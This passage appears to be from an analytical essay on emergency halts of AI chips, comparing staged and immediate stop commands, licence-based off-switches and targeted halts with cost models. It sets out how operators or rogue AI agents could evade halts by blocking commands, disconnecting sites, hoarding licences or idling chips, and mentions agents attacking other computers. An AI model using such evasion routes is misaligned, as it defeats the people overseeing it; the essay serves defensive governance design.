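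Engineers staging a halt would therefore need other measurements. The guarantee processor could keep running after it has blocked the AI chip, and return a signed statement that it has carried out the command and can still receive new ones. If the statements stop arriving, something has probably gone wrong, although an operator could also have cut the connection. Chips outside the scope of the order should keep working at their usual speed, and engineers can check those in the ordinary way. Engineers can only be sure that the halted chips will start again by releasing some of them, which an authority may not want to do while the emergency lasts.

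## When waiting costs more than a faulty halt

A rough way to choose between a staged halt and an unstaged one is to estimate the harm from delay and the loss from a faulty command in dollars, then compare them. The figures below are illustrative, and several inputs could be off by a factor of ten.

### A simple model

Let h be the harm that each hour of delay causes, and T the hours that staging takes. Let p be the chance that the stop command is faulty, L the loss if it fails on every chip, and f the share of chips it reaches before engineers catch the fault. Pushing the command to every chip at once costs pL on average. Staging costs hT for the delay, plus pfL for the chips that the fault reaches anyway. Pushing at once is therefore cheaper when

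hT > p(1 − f)L.

Suppose a million chips each do work worth $3 an hour, and a faulty command would disable them all for five days. L is then 1,000,000 × $3 × 120 hours, or $360 million. If p is 2% and f is 1%, staging prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.99 × $360 million, or about $7.1 million. Over 48 hours of staging, that is $148,500 an hour. If waiting does more harm than that, the authority should send the order to all the chips immediately. If staging takes only one hour, the break-even harm is about $7.1 million an hour.

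The whole fleet does work worth $3 million an hour. A 48-hour rollout is therefore worthwhile only if each hour of delay does less than about $150,000 of harm, but a one-hour rollout can be worthwhile even if the delay does $6 million of harm an hour.

The $3 is a little higher than recent rental prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100 at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. At $2.35, the break-even for 48-hour staging falls to about $116,000 an hour. A fault that ruined the chips would raise the break-even far more. If owners had to replace them at, say, $30,000 each, L would be $30 billion and the break-even about $12.4 million an hour.

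The value of p is harder to check. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool Meta uses to update software on millions of machines. When the tool updated live machines running ordinary services, 5.4% of attempts failed, but engineers caught most failures early, with little or no effect on users. Faults that disable every machine must be much rarer, though a stop command that has never run on real hardware may be riskier than a routine update.

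The model also assumes that harm builds up steadily until the last stage, which doesn't fit a training run with weeks left or an attack by AI agents. If the authority doesn't know which chips are running the dangerous job, the average delay on the 48-hour schedule is 34.7 hours, and the break-even rises to about $205,500 an hour.

The formula leaves out the value of the harmless work that a general halt would also stop. During a 48-hour rollout, chips waiting for their stage would do work worth about $104 million. If nearly all of that work were harmless and the halt ended at the same time with or without staging, the break-even would be about $2.3 million an hour. Halting only the dangerous chips would let most of the harmless work continue.

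### Staging in an hour

Very short stages keep much of the benefit of staging because many serious faults appear quickly. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name that monitors software rollouts on Microsoft's Azure cloud and stops bad ones. In the team's experience, most catastrophic problems appear within an hour of a rollout. The system's first decision on whether to stop a rollout takes about five minutes. The faults behind the CrowdStrike outage and the Cloudflare outages of July 2019 and December 2025 also appeared within minutes.

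Meta already stages large updates quickly. Every three hours, it releases a new version of its largest service to more than half a million machines. The update goes first to machines that serve employees, then to those that handle 2% of public traffic, and then to the rest. Every minute, an automatic check compares error figures from the last three minutes with those from before the update. Grubic and colleagues warn that checks this short must be very accurate.

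Suppose a one-hour rollout catches 80% of serious faults in its first stage and misses the rest, while a 48-hour rollout catches them all. The 80% is a guess. The average total cost, in millions of dollars, would be:

| Harm per hour of delay | Push at once | One-hour staging | 48-hour staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| $148,500 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| $1 million | 7.2 | 2.5 | 48.1 |
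| $10 million | 7.2 | 11.5 | 480.1 |

On these figures, one-hour staging is the cheapest option when the harm is between about $30,000 and $5.7 million an hour. An authority that considers only a full rollout and an unstaged push would therefore often choose a more expensive option.

A short rollout can miss slow faults, such as a program that gradually uses up a machine's memory. One fault that Li and colleagues describe took more than 32 hours to detect. Other faults appear only when a customer does something unusual, such as opening a particular folder. Most of Meta's failed updates failed either very early or very late, and some of the late failures involved small losses of performance that engineers could see only at scale.

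A halted chip does no work, so faults that depend on the kind of work won't appear until it restarts. Engineers could look for some of these faults by restarting a few hundred of the first chips, provided they know those chips were doing harmless work, and then halting them again before the hour is up.

### When to install a security patch

Computer administrators face a similar choice when a software company releases a patch for a security flaw. The patch may break their systems if they install it immediately, but attackers may use the flaw if they wait. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) tried to work out the best time to install a patch.

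They compared two chances that change with a patch's age, t. The chance that the patch will turn out to be faulty, p_fail(t), falls as other people install it without trouble. The chance of a break-in without the patch, p_breach(t), rises as attackers build and share tools. If a break-in costs C times as much to recover from as a bad patch, and installation costs almost nothing, administrators should install the patch as soon as

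p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t).

To estimate p_fail, the researchers examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public list of vulnerabilities. Patches existed for 112 of them, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20, or about 18%. Half of these 20 problems were found within 17.5 days. Discoveries slowed noticeably after 10 days and again after 30, so the researchers suggested installing patches at one of those two points. They had no good general figure for p_breach, so they based the suggestion only on the record of faulty patches. That record is a small sample, with only 20 faulty patches.

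Shostack, who co-wrote the study, later said that administrators remember bad patches and forget the ones that work. Officials deciding how to send a halt could make the same mistake and overestimate p because of a single famous outage.

Beattie and colleagues treat sites that face a very high risk of attack and can test patches themselves as an extreme case of their model, where it is right to install patches immediately. An authority facing an attack in progress is in much the same position. AI may also be making the best time to patch earlier for everyone. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will let attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws very quickly. It recommends that organisations set a target time for getting critical patches onto every affected machine, and check which safeguards on deployment are critical and which come from "bureaucratic inertia".

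The study is better evidence for the form of the model than for any number in it. It covers only services that have to keep running and doesn't address when to switch one off, which is what a halt is for. Its advice also depends on other people installing the patch first, and the researchers note that waiting would be much less effective if everyone did it. Nobody would volunteer to test a halt on their own chips during an emergency, so whoever runs a staged rollout has to choose who goes first.

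### Rushed commands and failed halts

The model holds p fixed, but a command that engineers write in a hurry is more likely to contain a mistake that ordinary testing would have caught. About a third of Meta's releases for ordinary services failed, not counting cancelled releases, and builds and tests caught most of these failures. Li and colleagues report that 99.2% of the Azure rollouts that Gandalf flagged as suspicious never got past the test and trial environments.

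If haste raised p from 2% to 10%, the break-even would rise to $742,500 an hour for 48-hour staging and about $35.6 million an hour for one-hour staging. An emergency therefore strengthens the case for staging as well as for speed. This applies only to commands written during the emergency. If engineers had written and tested the command years earlier, sending it quickly would not make it more likely to contain a mistake.

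A faulty halt can also leave the dangerous job running, just as a faulty security patch sometimes leaves a vulnerability open. *Talos* (2017), which examined patches for open-source software, found nine vulnerabilities that took two to six attempts to patch correctly. In the 2002 study, three of the 19 replacement patches were also faulty.

If s is the chance that the command stops the dangerous job, pushing it immediately is cheaper when shT > p(1 − f)L. With s at 50%, the break-even for 48-hour staging doubles to $297,000 an hour. This assumes that engineers can't fix a failed command and resend it, which might be true if the operator has tampered with the chips. If they could, an immediate push would still save time because they would learn of the failure sooner.

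The worst fault would crash the guarantee processors without blocking the AI chips behind them. Staging would limit the crashes to 1% of the fleet if engineers caught the fault in the first stage. An unstaged push could leave the authority unable to stop any chip, and L would then include the harm that later halts could have prevented.

### Warning the target

A staged halt could give the operator of the dangerous job up to two days' warning. Once the first chips stop, the operator could copy the model's weights elsewhere or disconnect the data centre. If the warning gives the operator a 10% chance of escaping the halt, and an escape would do $1 billion of harm, staging would cost an extra $100 million on average, about 14 times what it saves by limiting faults.

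Shorter stages may do little to stop an operator from copying the weights, since an hour could be long enough. If the authority knows which cluster to stop, it can include that cluster in the first stage. If it doesn't, and the operator is likely to resist, the case for sending the order to every cluster at once is much stronger. The warning that early stages give matters less if the operator wants the halt to succeed, for example because it has lost control of its agents.

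Staging also puts operators in the early stages at a disadvantage. A cluster of 10,000 chips in the first stage would stop two days before half the fleet, losing work worth $1.44 million. Its owner might worry more about giving a rival developer two extra days. With security patches, by contrast, machines that wait are at a disadvantage, so administrators have a reason to install patches early. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the race between patching and attack and estimates that the share of systems open to attack through a given flaw peaks at 41% after 55 days.

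A state could also use the delay in a staged rollout to cheat. Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which a few approvers can extend the life of the current ruleset. They warn that an approver could sign a stricter ruleset and secretly sign an extension of the old one for some of its own data centres. They suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that cannot sign two conflicting versions. However, a staged halt keeps some chips on the old rules while others stop, so the device would have to allow both for a time. During that time, other states couldn't easily tell a chip waiting for its stage from one whose owner was cheating.

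### When the harm could be catastrophic

People who think advanced AI could cause human extinction may reject this calculation because they think h could be so large that any loss of computing time is negligible by comparison. Aarne and Petrie mention a similar argument for letting any major state veto AI development, because its implications are "potentially existential".

The formula seems to support this view. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. If a 48-hour delay raised the chance of that catastrophe by more than about one in 14 million, sending the halt order immediately would be worth the risk of a faulty command. The threshold would be lower for extinction.

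But no official could tell a chance of one in 14 million from zero, so almost any alarm, even an anonymous tip or a misread log, would seem to justify an unstaged push. If each alarm led to a newly written command with a 2% chance of a serious fault, a fleet-wide outage would become more likely than not after 35 alarms.

Outages and false alarms could make a catastrophe more likely, because states might disable the halt mechanism or ignore the next order. This matters even to someone who is worried enough about extinction to accept one outage in every 50 alarms. Suppose an unstaged push has a 2% chance of causing an outage that leads states to abandon the mechanism, and there is a 1% chance of a later catastrophe that only the mechanism could prevent. The push then raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 × 0.01, or one in 5,000. If staging would avoid the outage, skipping it makes sense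 only when the delay would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than that. The size of the catastrophe hardly affects this comparison, because it is the same on both sides.

These probabilities are guesses, but there is some evidence that false alarms reduce trust. Li and colleagues report that engineers who waste time on them stop trusting the monitoring system. In one case, Gandalf correctly blocked an update, but the team responsible for the update thought the failures were unrelated and had the block lifted. The team looked more closely only after Gandalf blocked the update again at the next stage. At Meta, the false alarm rate for the largest services reached 41.3%, counting updates that people allowed to continue after a check had reported a problem.

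Chip owners may also have little tolerance for outages. Petrie and Aarne want false positives to be rare and guess that developers would normally consider a 1–2% increase in cost a significant burden. An owner with one five-day outage a year would lose about 1.4% of its computing time.

Strong evidence of danger, such as logs showing agents breaking into other companies' computers, could easily justify sending the halt to all chips at once. If the evidence is weaker, the authority could stage the halt over one hour instead of 48. This would remove about 98% of the delay and still give engineers a chance to catch a command that crashes chips within minutes of arriving.

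## Ways to halt chips without waiting for a staged update

A *fast path* is a way to halt chips without going through the normal stages of an update. An authority has four main options. It could push a new rule to every chip at once, send a signed stop command that the installed firmware already recognises, or refuse to renew the licences that chips need to keep running. It could also order the operator to shut the chips down, and try to cut the power if the operator refuses.

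| Fast path | Time from order to stop | If the operator refuses | What a fault can harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule for every chip | Hours or days to write, test and sign, then perhaps minutes | Operator can ignore it until a licence runs out | Every chip that installs it, possibly beyond remote repair |
| Signed stop command | Time to sign, then perhaps minutes | Operator can block the message until a licence runs out | Every chip it names |
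| Refusal to renew licences | Whatever time the licences have left, from minutes to months | Chips stop anyway, unless someone has defeated the hardware | Every chip that depends on the licensing service |
| Order to the operator, or power cut | Minutes to hours | No effect, unless the authority controls the site or its electricity | Everything at the site, including ordinary processors |

### New rules and stop commands

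A new rule is the most flexible of the four ways to halt chips, because it could ban one kind of training and leave everything else running. However, engineers have to write the rule and approvers have to examine it before anyone can send it, and the chips will never have run it before.

Less can go wrong with a stop command, because it only triggers code that engineers could have released years earlier through an ordinary staged rollout. The message could be very short, with a list of chips, the signatures, and a serial number so that nobody can reuse an old command.

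Cloudflare's killswitch also relied on installed code, but it caused an outage the first time engineers used it on one type of rule. Engineers would therefore need to test a stop command in every state a chip might be in, such as when it is saving a copy of a model, installing an update or already halted.

A stop command would be a good fit for Petrie and Aarne's idea of requiring fewer signatures for changes within a fixed range, perhaps a smaller majority instead of a supermajority. The approvers accept the range when they sign the firmware, so a later change only selects a setting they have already agreed to allow.

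A halt could be one of these settings. Lowering the cap on operations to zero would stop the chips, but the cap can take any value up to 10^26, which is far too many to test. A separate switch would have only two values, "run" and "stop", and engineers could test the change in both directions.

Fewer signatures would also save time. In the earlier example of seven approvers, the third signed after 3 hours and the last after 60. If a rule change required all seven signatures and the stop switch required any three, the stop command would be ready 57 hours sooner. (A thief would also need only three stolen keys to halt the fleet.)

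Delivery might take only seconds, as it did on Cloudflare's configuration system, although nobody has published a comparable measurement for governed chips. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda drawn up with more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, describes engineering as still the main barrier to using hardware to block or halt jobs. It also says that checking emergency mechanisms against human error and exploitation by increasingly capable AI is a significant challenge.

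A new rule or a stop command is little use against an operator who doesn't want to stop, because both have to cross a network the operator controls. The operator can filter them out or unplug the cable. AI agents that had taken over that network might be able to do the same.

### Orders to the operator

The simplest way to halt chips quickly needs no special hardware. A government can order a company to stop, and the company's staff can end the jobs running on the chips with the tools they use every day. They can also save a copy of the work first and keep important services running elsewhere.

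The US government gave an order of this kind in June 2026, when it directed the AI developer Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order but complied. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days later.

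That is faster than a 48-hour rollout, and even a one-hour rollout would have saved little time. But the order concerned access to two models and did not require any chips to stop. It also worked because Anthropic is an American company that chose to obey. An operator in a rival state could ignore such an order, and one that had lost control of its agents might be unable to comply even if it wanted to. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but was absent, the incidents involving agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for one, not the legal authority. Two language models coded the incidents, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain.

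Cutting the power stops the chips whether or not the operator agrees, if the authority controls the electricity supply and the site's batteries and generators run out or fail. Of the four methods, only this one would also directly stop programs on ordinary processors. However, a training run loses the work done since its last saved copy, and any other services at the site go down too. Song and colleagues point out that an off-switch may first have to hand critical tasks, such as driving, to another system, and a sudden loss of power leaves no time for this.

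### Refusing to renew licences

A chip that needs a licence to run stops unless a new licence arrives, so the authority can halt it without sending it a message. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this "a controllable pause button" and notes that licences could be delivered over a network or on physical media.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing scheme that some existing chips might support after a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries an ID number and grants a number of clock cycles. The chip accepts a licence only if its ID is higher than that of the last one it used. It counts down the cycles as it works, and halts at zero unless it finds another valid licence in its memory. The paper's example licence grants 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running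 at 1.7 GHz.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the check into the AI chip's own circuits. Each chip would contain thousands of small *security blocks*, and each block would control some essential function, such as addition or the routing of data. The process has four steps:

1. The block generates a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once, and the chip's owner passes this to the authorizer.
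2. If the authorizer approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature and adds the amount granted to its *usage allowance*.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops performing its function until it receives another licence.

An owner can't reuse an old licence, because the next nonce will be different. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100's area.

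Petrie chose this design, a dead man's switch, because no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The same reasoning applies to a known data centre whose operator has cut the connection. The authority needs to know only which chips it is refusing to license, not where they are.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever a chip loses power. Every chip would therefore start up halted and begin work when its first licence arrived, so ordinary restarts would keep testing whether halted chips can resume. The reset also makes power cuts more effective, since even a brief one would leave the chips needing new licences before they could work again.

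Under the five-of-seven test, any three approvers could halt the chips by refusing to sign licences, whereas a new rule would need five to agree. Aarne and Petrie instead describe operating licences that need a signature from only one of a group of major states, so all of them would have to refuse before a chip stopped. This guards against a few approvers using refusal to coerce everyone else, but a state in the group that was running a dangerous project could license its own chips.

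### How long the chips keep running

Suppose a licence lets a chip run for a time V, and the chip gets a new one at intervals of R, which resets its remaining time to V. When renewals stop, the chip's latest licence is between 0 and R old, so the chip stops between V − R and V later. If chips renew at evenly spread times, the average delay is V − R/2.

V and R also determine how long the fleet can keep running if the licensing service fails by accident. If it fails just as a chip is due to renew, the chip's license has V − R left. No chip has less time than this, so an outage shorter than V − R stops no chips.

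| | V = 72 hours, R = 24 hours | V = 60 minutes, R = 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| When chips stop after renewals cease | 48 to 72 hours | 50 to 60 minutes |
| Average delay | 60 hours | 55 minutes |
| Outages that stop nothing | Shorter than 48 hours | Shorter than 50 minutes |
| Operations a 100,000-chip cluster could still perform | 7 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Renewals for a million chips | About 12 a second | About 1,700 a second |

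Refusing to renew 72-hour licences would halt chips more slowly than a staged rollout. The first chips would stop at 48 hours, when a staged rollout would be reaching its last chips, and the average delay would be 60 hours instead of 34.7. During that delay, the 100,000-chip cluster could far exceed the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. One-hour licences would hold it to about a seventh of that limit.

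A large training job might stall early in the window, when the first of its chips stopped. The operator could restart the job on the remaining chips but would keep losing more.

A cooperative site could stop sooner than this. Since each licence specifies a minimum ruleset version, an authority could issue licences that name a version no chip has yet. Sites that renew automatically would load them and stop within R, while an operator who noticed could keep the old licence and run for up to V. A mistyped version number could also cause an outage, because every chip that renewed automatically would stop within R, however long V was. Routine licences would need their own checks to keep such a mistake from reaching the whole fleet.

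### Choosing the length of a licence

A shorter licence period, V, allows a faster halt but leaves less time to repair the licensing service. If the service fails for longer than V, every chip stops, much as it would after a faulty stop command to the whole fleet. Choosing V therefore still involves a trade-off between speed and safety.

Chips on one-hour licences would keep running if their licensing service failed for as long as Cloudflare's network did in July 2019 or on 5 December 2025. They would all stop in an outage lasting hours, like Cloudflare's in November 2025 or February 2026.

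Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that engineers have time to restore communications by another route. In an emergency, they could use satellite links or carry storage devices to the site. Neither option would be of much use if a chip's licence had only 50 minutes left.

The earlier example, in which a million chips each do work worth $3 an hour, allows a rough comparison of short and long licences. Suppose the licensing service fails for six hours once a year. With one-hour licences, the chips would stop after 55 minutes on average and lose about five hours of work, worth $15.3 million. With 72-hour licences, they would lose nothing. Now suppose an authority needs to halt one dangerous cluster every ten years and can do so only by refusing its licences. The longer licences would delay that halt by an extra 59 hours, which averages 5.9 hours a year. One-hour licences are then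 worth their cost only if each hour of delay does more than about $2.6 million of harm.

A licence length in between does better than either over a wide range of hourly harm. If licences last 8 hours (V) and are renewed every hour (R), the chips stop after 7 to 8 hours, and a six-hour outage doesn't stop any of them. On the same assumptions, one-hour licences would be cheaper than eight-hour ones only if the harm exceeded about $23 million an hour. V − R should therefore be a little longer than the longest outage engineers expect, but a future outage may be longer than any they have on record. The licensing service might also fail during the emergency itself, if hackers or AI agents attack it.

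Very short renewal intervals cause other problems. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 security blocks per chip, each receiving two licences a day. If a million such chips renewed every ten minutes instead, they would need about 1.7 million signatures a second. No official could consider each one, so approvers would have to automate signing and keep their keys ready at all times. To refuse, they would then have to switch off an automatic service.

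Ten-minute renewals would also be impractical for data centres that keep their chips off outside networks. Petrie estimates that the nonces require about 10 kilobytes of output, and warns that owners may worry about someone using this channel to smuggle data out. If the figure is for one chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips would send out 0.1 gigabytes a day with daily renewals and 14.4 gigabytes with ten-minute ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, devices that would let licences in but no data out. A data diode would also block the nonces, so the authorizer would have to predict them. One of Petrie's alternative designs might allow this, because it builds each nonce from a block's ID and a running count instead of a random number. However, each renewal permanently uses up one bit of memory. Over five years, daily licences would use about 2,000 bits per block, and ten-minute licences more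 than 260,000.

Existing chips may not support short licences. Petrie's firmware version could record used licences in spare permanent memory, but a chip might have only tens or hundreds of bits of it. If a chip had 100 bits and used one per licence, each licence would need to cover about 18 days for the chip to last five years. A chip without enough memory could instead request permission every time it started up, but this makes the system more complicated.

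Letting chips run at reduced capacity after expiry would make outages less disruptive. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for this as an alternative to a complete shutdown. Reduced capacity would also weaken the halt, because if the 100,000-chip cluster ran at a tenth of its speed, it would still reach 10^24 operations in under three days.

### Licences that last longer than they should

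V should be the total running time left on all the licences an operator holds, which may be much longer than one licence. Petrie's firmware design ideally lets a chip store several licences so that it doesn't stop unnecessarily. If a regulator has issued four week-long licences in advance, refusing a fifth could take a month to have any effect. Owners might also deliberately save licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests regulators could require proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

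The 2025 off-switch has a related weakness, because each licence adds to the allowance instead of replacing it. If an authorizer granted 72 hours of computing every day, a chip running continuously would use 24 and save 48, and after a month it would have 60 days in reserve. The authorizer could instead grant 72 hours at the start and then 24 hours a day, but a chip that loses power needs the full 72 hours again, and an owner might falsely claim a power loss. It would be simpler for the block to cap its allowance at V, whatever it receives.

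An allowance counted in operations or clock cycles also doesn't run down while a chip is idle, so the owner could leave some chips unused and save their allowance for after a halt order. Petrie and Aarne note this risk with cycle counters and suggest usage reports as a partial remedy. A secure clock would avoid it, because the licence would expire on time whether or not the chip was in use.

A power cut, by contrast, resets the off-switch to zero, so a chip that restarts while the licensing service is down can't run, even if it had two days left. So the rule that an outage shorter than V − R stops no chips applies only to chips that stay switched on.

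If every copy of the signing keys were destroyed, the chips could never run again, because the matching public keys are built permanently into the off-switch's circuits. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. This would limit the damage from a lost key too.

Commercial licensing can also fail while its servers are working. NVIDIA requires computers that use its licensed software to obtain a licence when they start up. According to an NVIDIA support note (2025), a virtual machine that shuts down improperly can keep its licence for seven days, which can leave the server with none for other machines. NVIDIA's solution is to lend licences for a shorter period. These licences cover software features and are limited in number, whereas an authority could sign as many chip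 licences as it liked. It would still have to keep an accurate record of which chips held them.

### Three-month lifetimes

Aarne and Petrie suggest that each ruleset last about three months. The first versions might last only one month, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly. These lifetimes are meant to keep chips up to date and are far too long for an emergency. If operators installed a new version every 30 days and each version lasted 90 days from installation, the chips would stop 60 to 90 days after the updates ceased. In that time, the 100,000-chip cluster could complete two or three training runs of 10^26 operations.

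If each version instead expired on a fixed date, all the chips would stop at the same time. The delay could be anything from a few minutes to three months, depending on when the emergency happened.

Aarne and Petrie accept that lifetimes may need to be shorter if AI develops so fast that the rules need frequent changes. But a ruleset is much harder to replace than a licence. If each ruleset lasted a week, engineers would spend two days of every week on a 48-hour rollout. Approvers could extend the old version instead, which requires no new code. It would be simpler to keep the two timers separate, with a ruleset that lasts months and an operating licence that lasts hours or days.

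### Combining long licences with a stop command

An authority could use a stop command for a quick halt and keep licences that last several days as a backup. Connected sites that cooperated might stop within minutes once the signatures were ready. The rest would stop when their licences ran out. Because the licences could last that long, an outage of the licensing service would rarely stop any chips.

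How much time this saves depends on where the dangerous job is running. Suppose the command stops every reachable chip almost immediately, and the others have 72-hour licences that they renew daily. If there is a 10% chance that the job is on a chip the command can't stop, the average delay is about 6 hours. If the chance is 50%, the average is 30 hours, only slightly less than the 34.7 hours of a staged rollout. If a state is deliberately cheating, the chance may be close to 100%, and combining the command with these licences would be slower than a staged rollout, if the rollout could reach every chip. With 8-hour licences renewed hourly, the delay would be at most 8 hours even then, provided the state couldn't sign its own licences or defeat the hardware.

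The two mechanisms also protect against each other's faults, if they use separate circuits. If a stop command crashed the guarantee processors but left the AI chips running, the security blocks inside those chips would still count down to zero and stop them. But a faulty command could disable the whole fleet after a few days if the crash kept new licences from reaching the chips.

An authority could make the command harder for operators to ignore by tying it to licence renewal. Before renewing a chip's licence, the authority could require a signed statement from the chip's guarantee processor that the processor had received the latest command. An operator who disconnected a site to avoid the command would then get no more licences, though the chips could keep running until they used up the licences they already had.

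Sites that stay offline for security reasons would have the slowest halts, because they need long licences when someone has to carry each batch in by hand. If the authority gives longer licences to any site that disconnects, operators who want more time to resist a halt have a reason to disconnect. The authority could insist on shorter licences and more frequent deliveries, or station inspectors at the largest of these sites who could deliver the stop command in person.

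## Halting only the chips or the work that matter

A *targeted halt* stops only part of the fleet. Whoever orders one has to decide which chips and which kinds of work to stop, how abruptly, and for how long. A narrow halt can also be fast, because engineers have less reason to stage it. If a command goes to only a few chips, a fault in it should disable only those few.

### Choosing the target

The narrowest halt order lists individual chips. Petrie's licences suit this well, because an authority can withhold them one chip at a time. An order could instead name a cluster, a site or an operator, but then someone has to look up the chips in a register.

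Chips could be halted by region without a list. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that time the replies from an authorised *landmark server* to verify that they are close to it, and lock down if they can't. Switching off the landmark would halt all the chips that depended on it, whoever owned them. However, Petrie and colleagues expect these measurements to show only which country a chip is in, unless the landmark is very close to it.

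A halt can also cover only some kinds of work. Barnett and colleagues distinguish between restricting training, inference (running a finished model) and post-training, which adapts a model after its main training run. A ban on training achieves little if the dangerous model already exists, so the halt then has to cover inference. If the model is still in training, existing AI services can keep running. An authority could also block only new jobs while it reviews a training limit, but this would not stop a dangerous run already under way.

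The chips would need a way to distinguish these kinds of work. Petrie and Aarne propose that guarantee processors log the operations in each job and that software classify the job from those logs. They expect that counting the chips a job links together, or the operations it has used, will be fairly straightforward. They leave harder checks for later, such as whether the job is adjusting a model's weights. Early governed chips might therefore be able to halt every job above a certain size before they could identify and halt every training job. Aarne and Petrie also consider separate rules for chips used in research and chips used to run finished models. An authority could then halt the research chips without classifying each job, provided operators couldn't move training onto the other chips.

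The mildest way to restrict the chosen work is to slow it down. The authority could also let the job save its progress before it stops, or cut the power immediately. (The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, provides for graduated measures too.)

Finally, a stop command could carry an expiry time, so that chips resume work unless the authority renews the halt. This limits the cost of a mistake. Halting the wrong 20,000 chips for 24 hours would waste about $1.4 million of computing at $3 per chip-hour, and nobody would have to remember to release them. But the operator of a dangerous job could wait for the halt to expire.

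### Three ways to stop a training run

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine, called *stop categories*, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for robots. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on. Schneider Electric calls the immediate removal of power an "uncontrolled stop" because the machine no longer has power to bring itself to rest.

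Suppose, for illustration, that a training run on 100,000 chips saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model and the state of its training, once an hour, and that each save takes five minutes. The table shows how each kind of stop would affect the run.

| Kind of stop | Training lost | What the operator still has |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power at once (category 0) | Up to an hour, 30 minutes on average, worth about $150,000 | The last hourly checkpoint |
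| Save, then cut power (category 1) | Almost none | A checkpoint from the moment of the halt |
| Pause with power on (category 2) | None | The model in the chips' memory, ready to resume |

The lost training costs little compared with the idle chips if the halt lasts several days. Keeping 100,000 chips idle for five days would cost $36 million, 240 times as much as losing half an hour of work. With only one checkpoint a day, an immediate power cut would lose 12 hours of work on average, worth $3.6 million, so there would be a stronger case for saving a checkpoint before cutting power.

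Saving the run gives the operator a new copy of a model that the authority considers dangerous, although that copy would be only slightly more advanced than the last hourly one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could encrypt a model's weights before they leave the chip, so that only specific governed chips could decrypt them. The operator could then save the run but couldn't continue it on other hardware while those chips remained halted.

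When AI agents are attacking other computers, five minutes matter more. At the average rate of the Hugging Face intrusion, agents would take about 20 more actions in that time. There may also be no checkpoint to save. Pausing the chips with the power on would stop the agents as fast as cutting the power, and would preserve the contents of the chips' memory for investigators.

The machine standard doesn't allow this kind of stop in an emergency. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, engineers may use category 2 only when a machine changes its operating mode, never to shut it down when there is danger. A manual from the motor manufacturer JVL requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, and to override all other functions.

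A stop command that makes a guarantee processor block its AI chip is closest to category 2, because the chip keeps its power. The same caution applies, because a powered chip could resume the dangerous job if its guarantee processor fails, just as a powered machine could start moving again if its controller fails. But cutting the power is less reliable for chips than for factory machines, because the chips' operator may want the job to continue and can switch the power back on. Petrie's off-switch would address this by requiring a new licence after every loss of power. The authority could therefore pause the chips first, collect any evidence it needed from their memory, and then have the power cut off.

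### A smaller target lowers the break-even

In the earlier model, the loss from a faulty command was $360 million because it disabled a million chips for five days. If the command addresses only 2% of the fleet, or 20,000 chips, the same fault costs

20,000 × $3 × 120 hours = $7.2 million.

If the chance of a fault is still 2%, staging the command prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.99 × $7.2 million, or about $142,600. Over 48 hours, the break-even harm from waiting falls from $148,500 to about $2,970 an hour, which is less than a twentieth of the $60,000 of work the 20,000 chips do each hour. A 48-hour rollout makes sense only if waiting does less harm than that, and few jobs that do so little harm would justify a halt order.

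One-hour staging is still worth considering. The other thresholds also fall to 2% of their earlier values, so a one-hour rollout is the cheapest choice when delay does between about $600 and $114,000 of harm an hour. If all 20,000 chips are working on one training run, staging may cause almost no delay, because stopping the first 200 would make the others wait. Engineers could check the stopped chips while the run was stalled and halt the rest before the operator restarted the run without those 200.

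This calculation assumes that a faulty command can't affect chips outside its target. A mistake in the address is the simplest way for that assumption to fail. If an empty chip list in a stop command meant "all chips", a blank value like the one behind Cloudflare's February 2026 outage would halt the whole fleet.

A command can also disrupt chips it doesn't name. If the authority broadcasts one message to the entire fleet, every guarantee processor has to read the list of target chips to check whether its own chip is on it. A bug in the code that reads the list could crash every processor. Even without such a bug, chips that share a job, a licensing service or a network with a target might fail.

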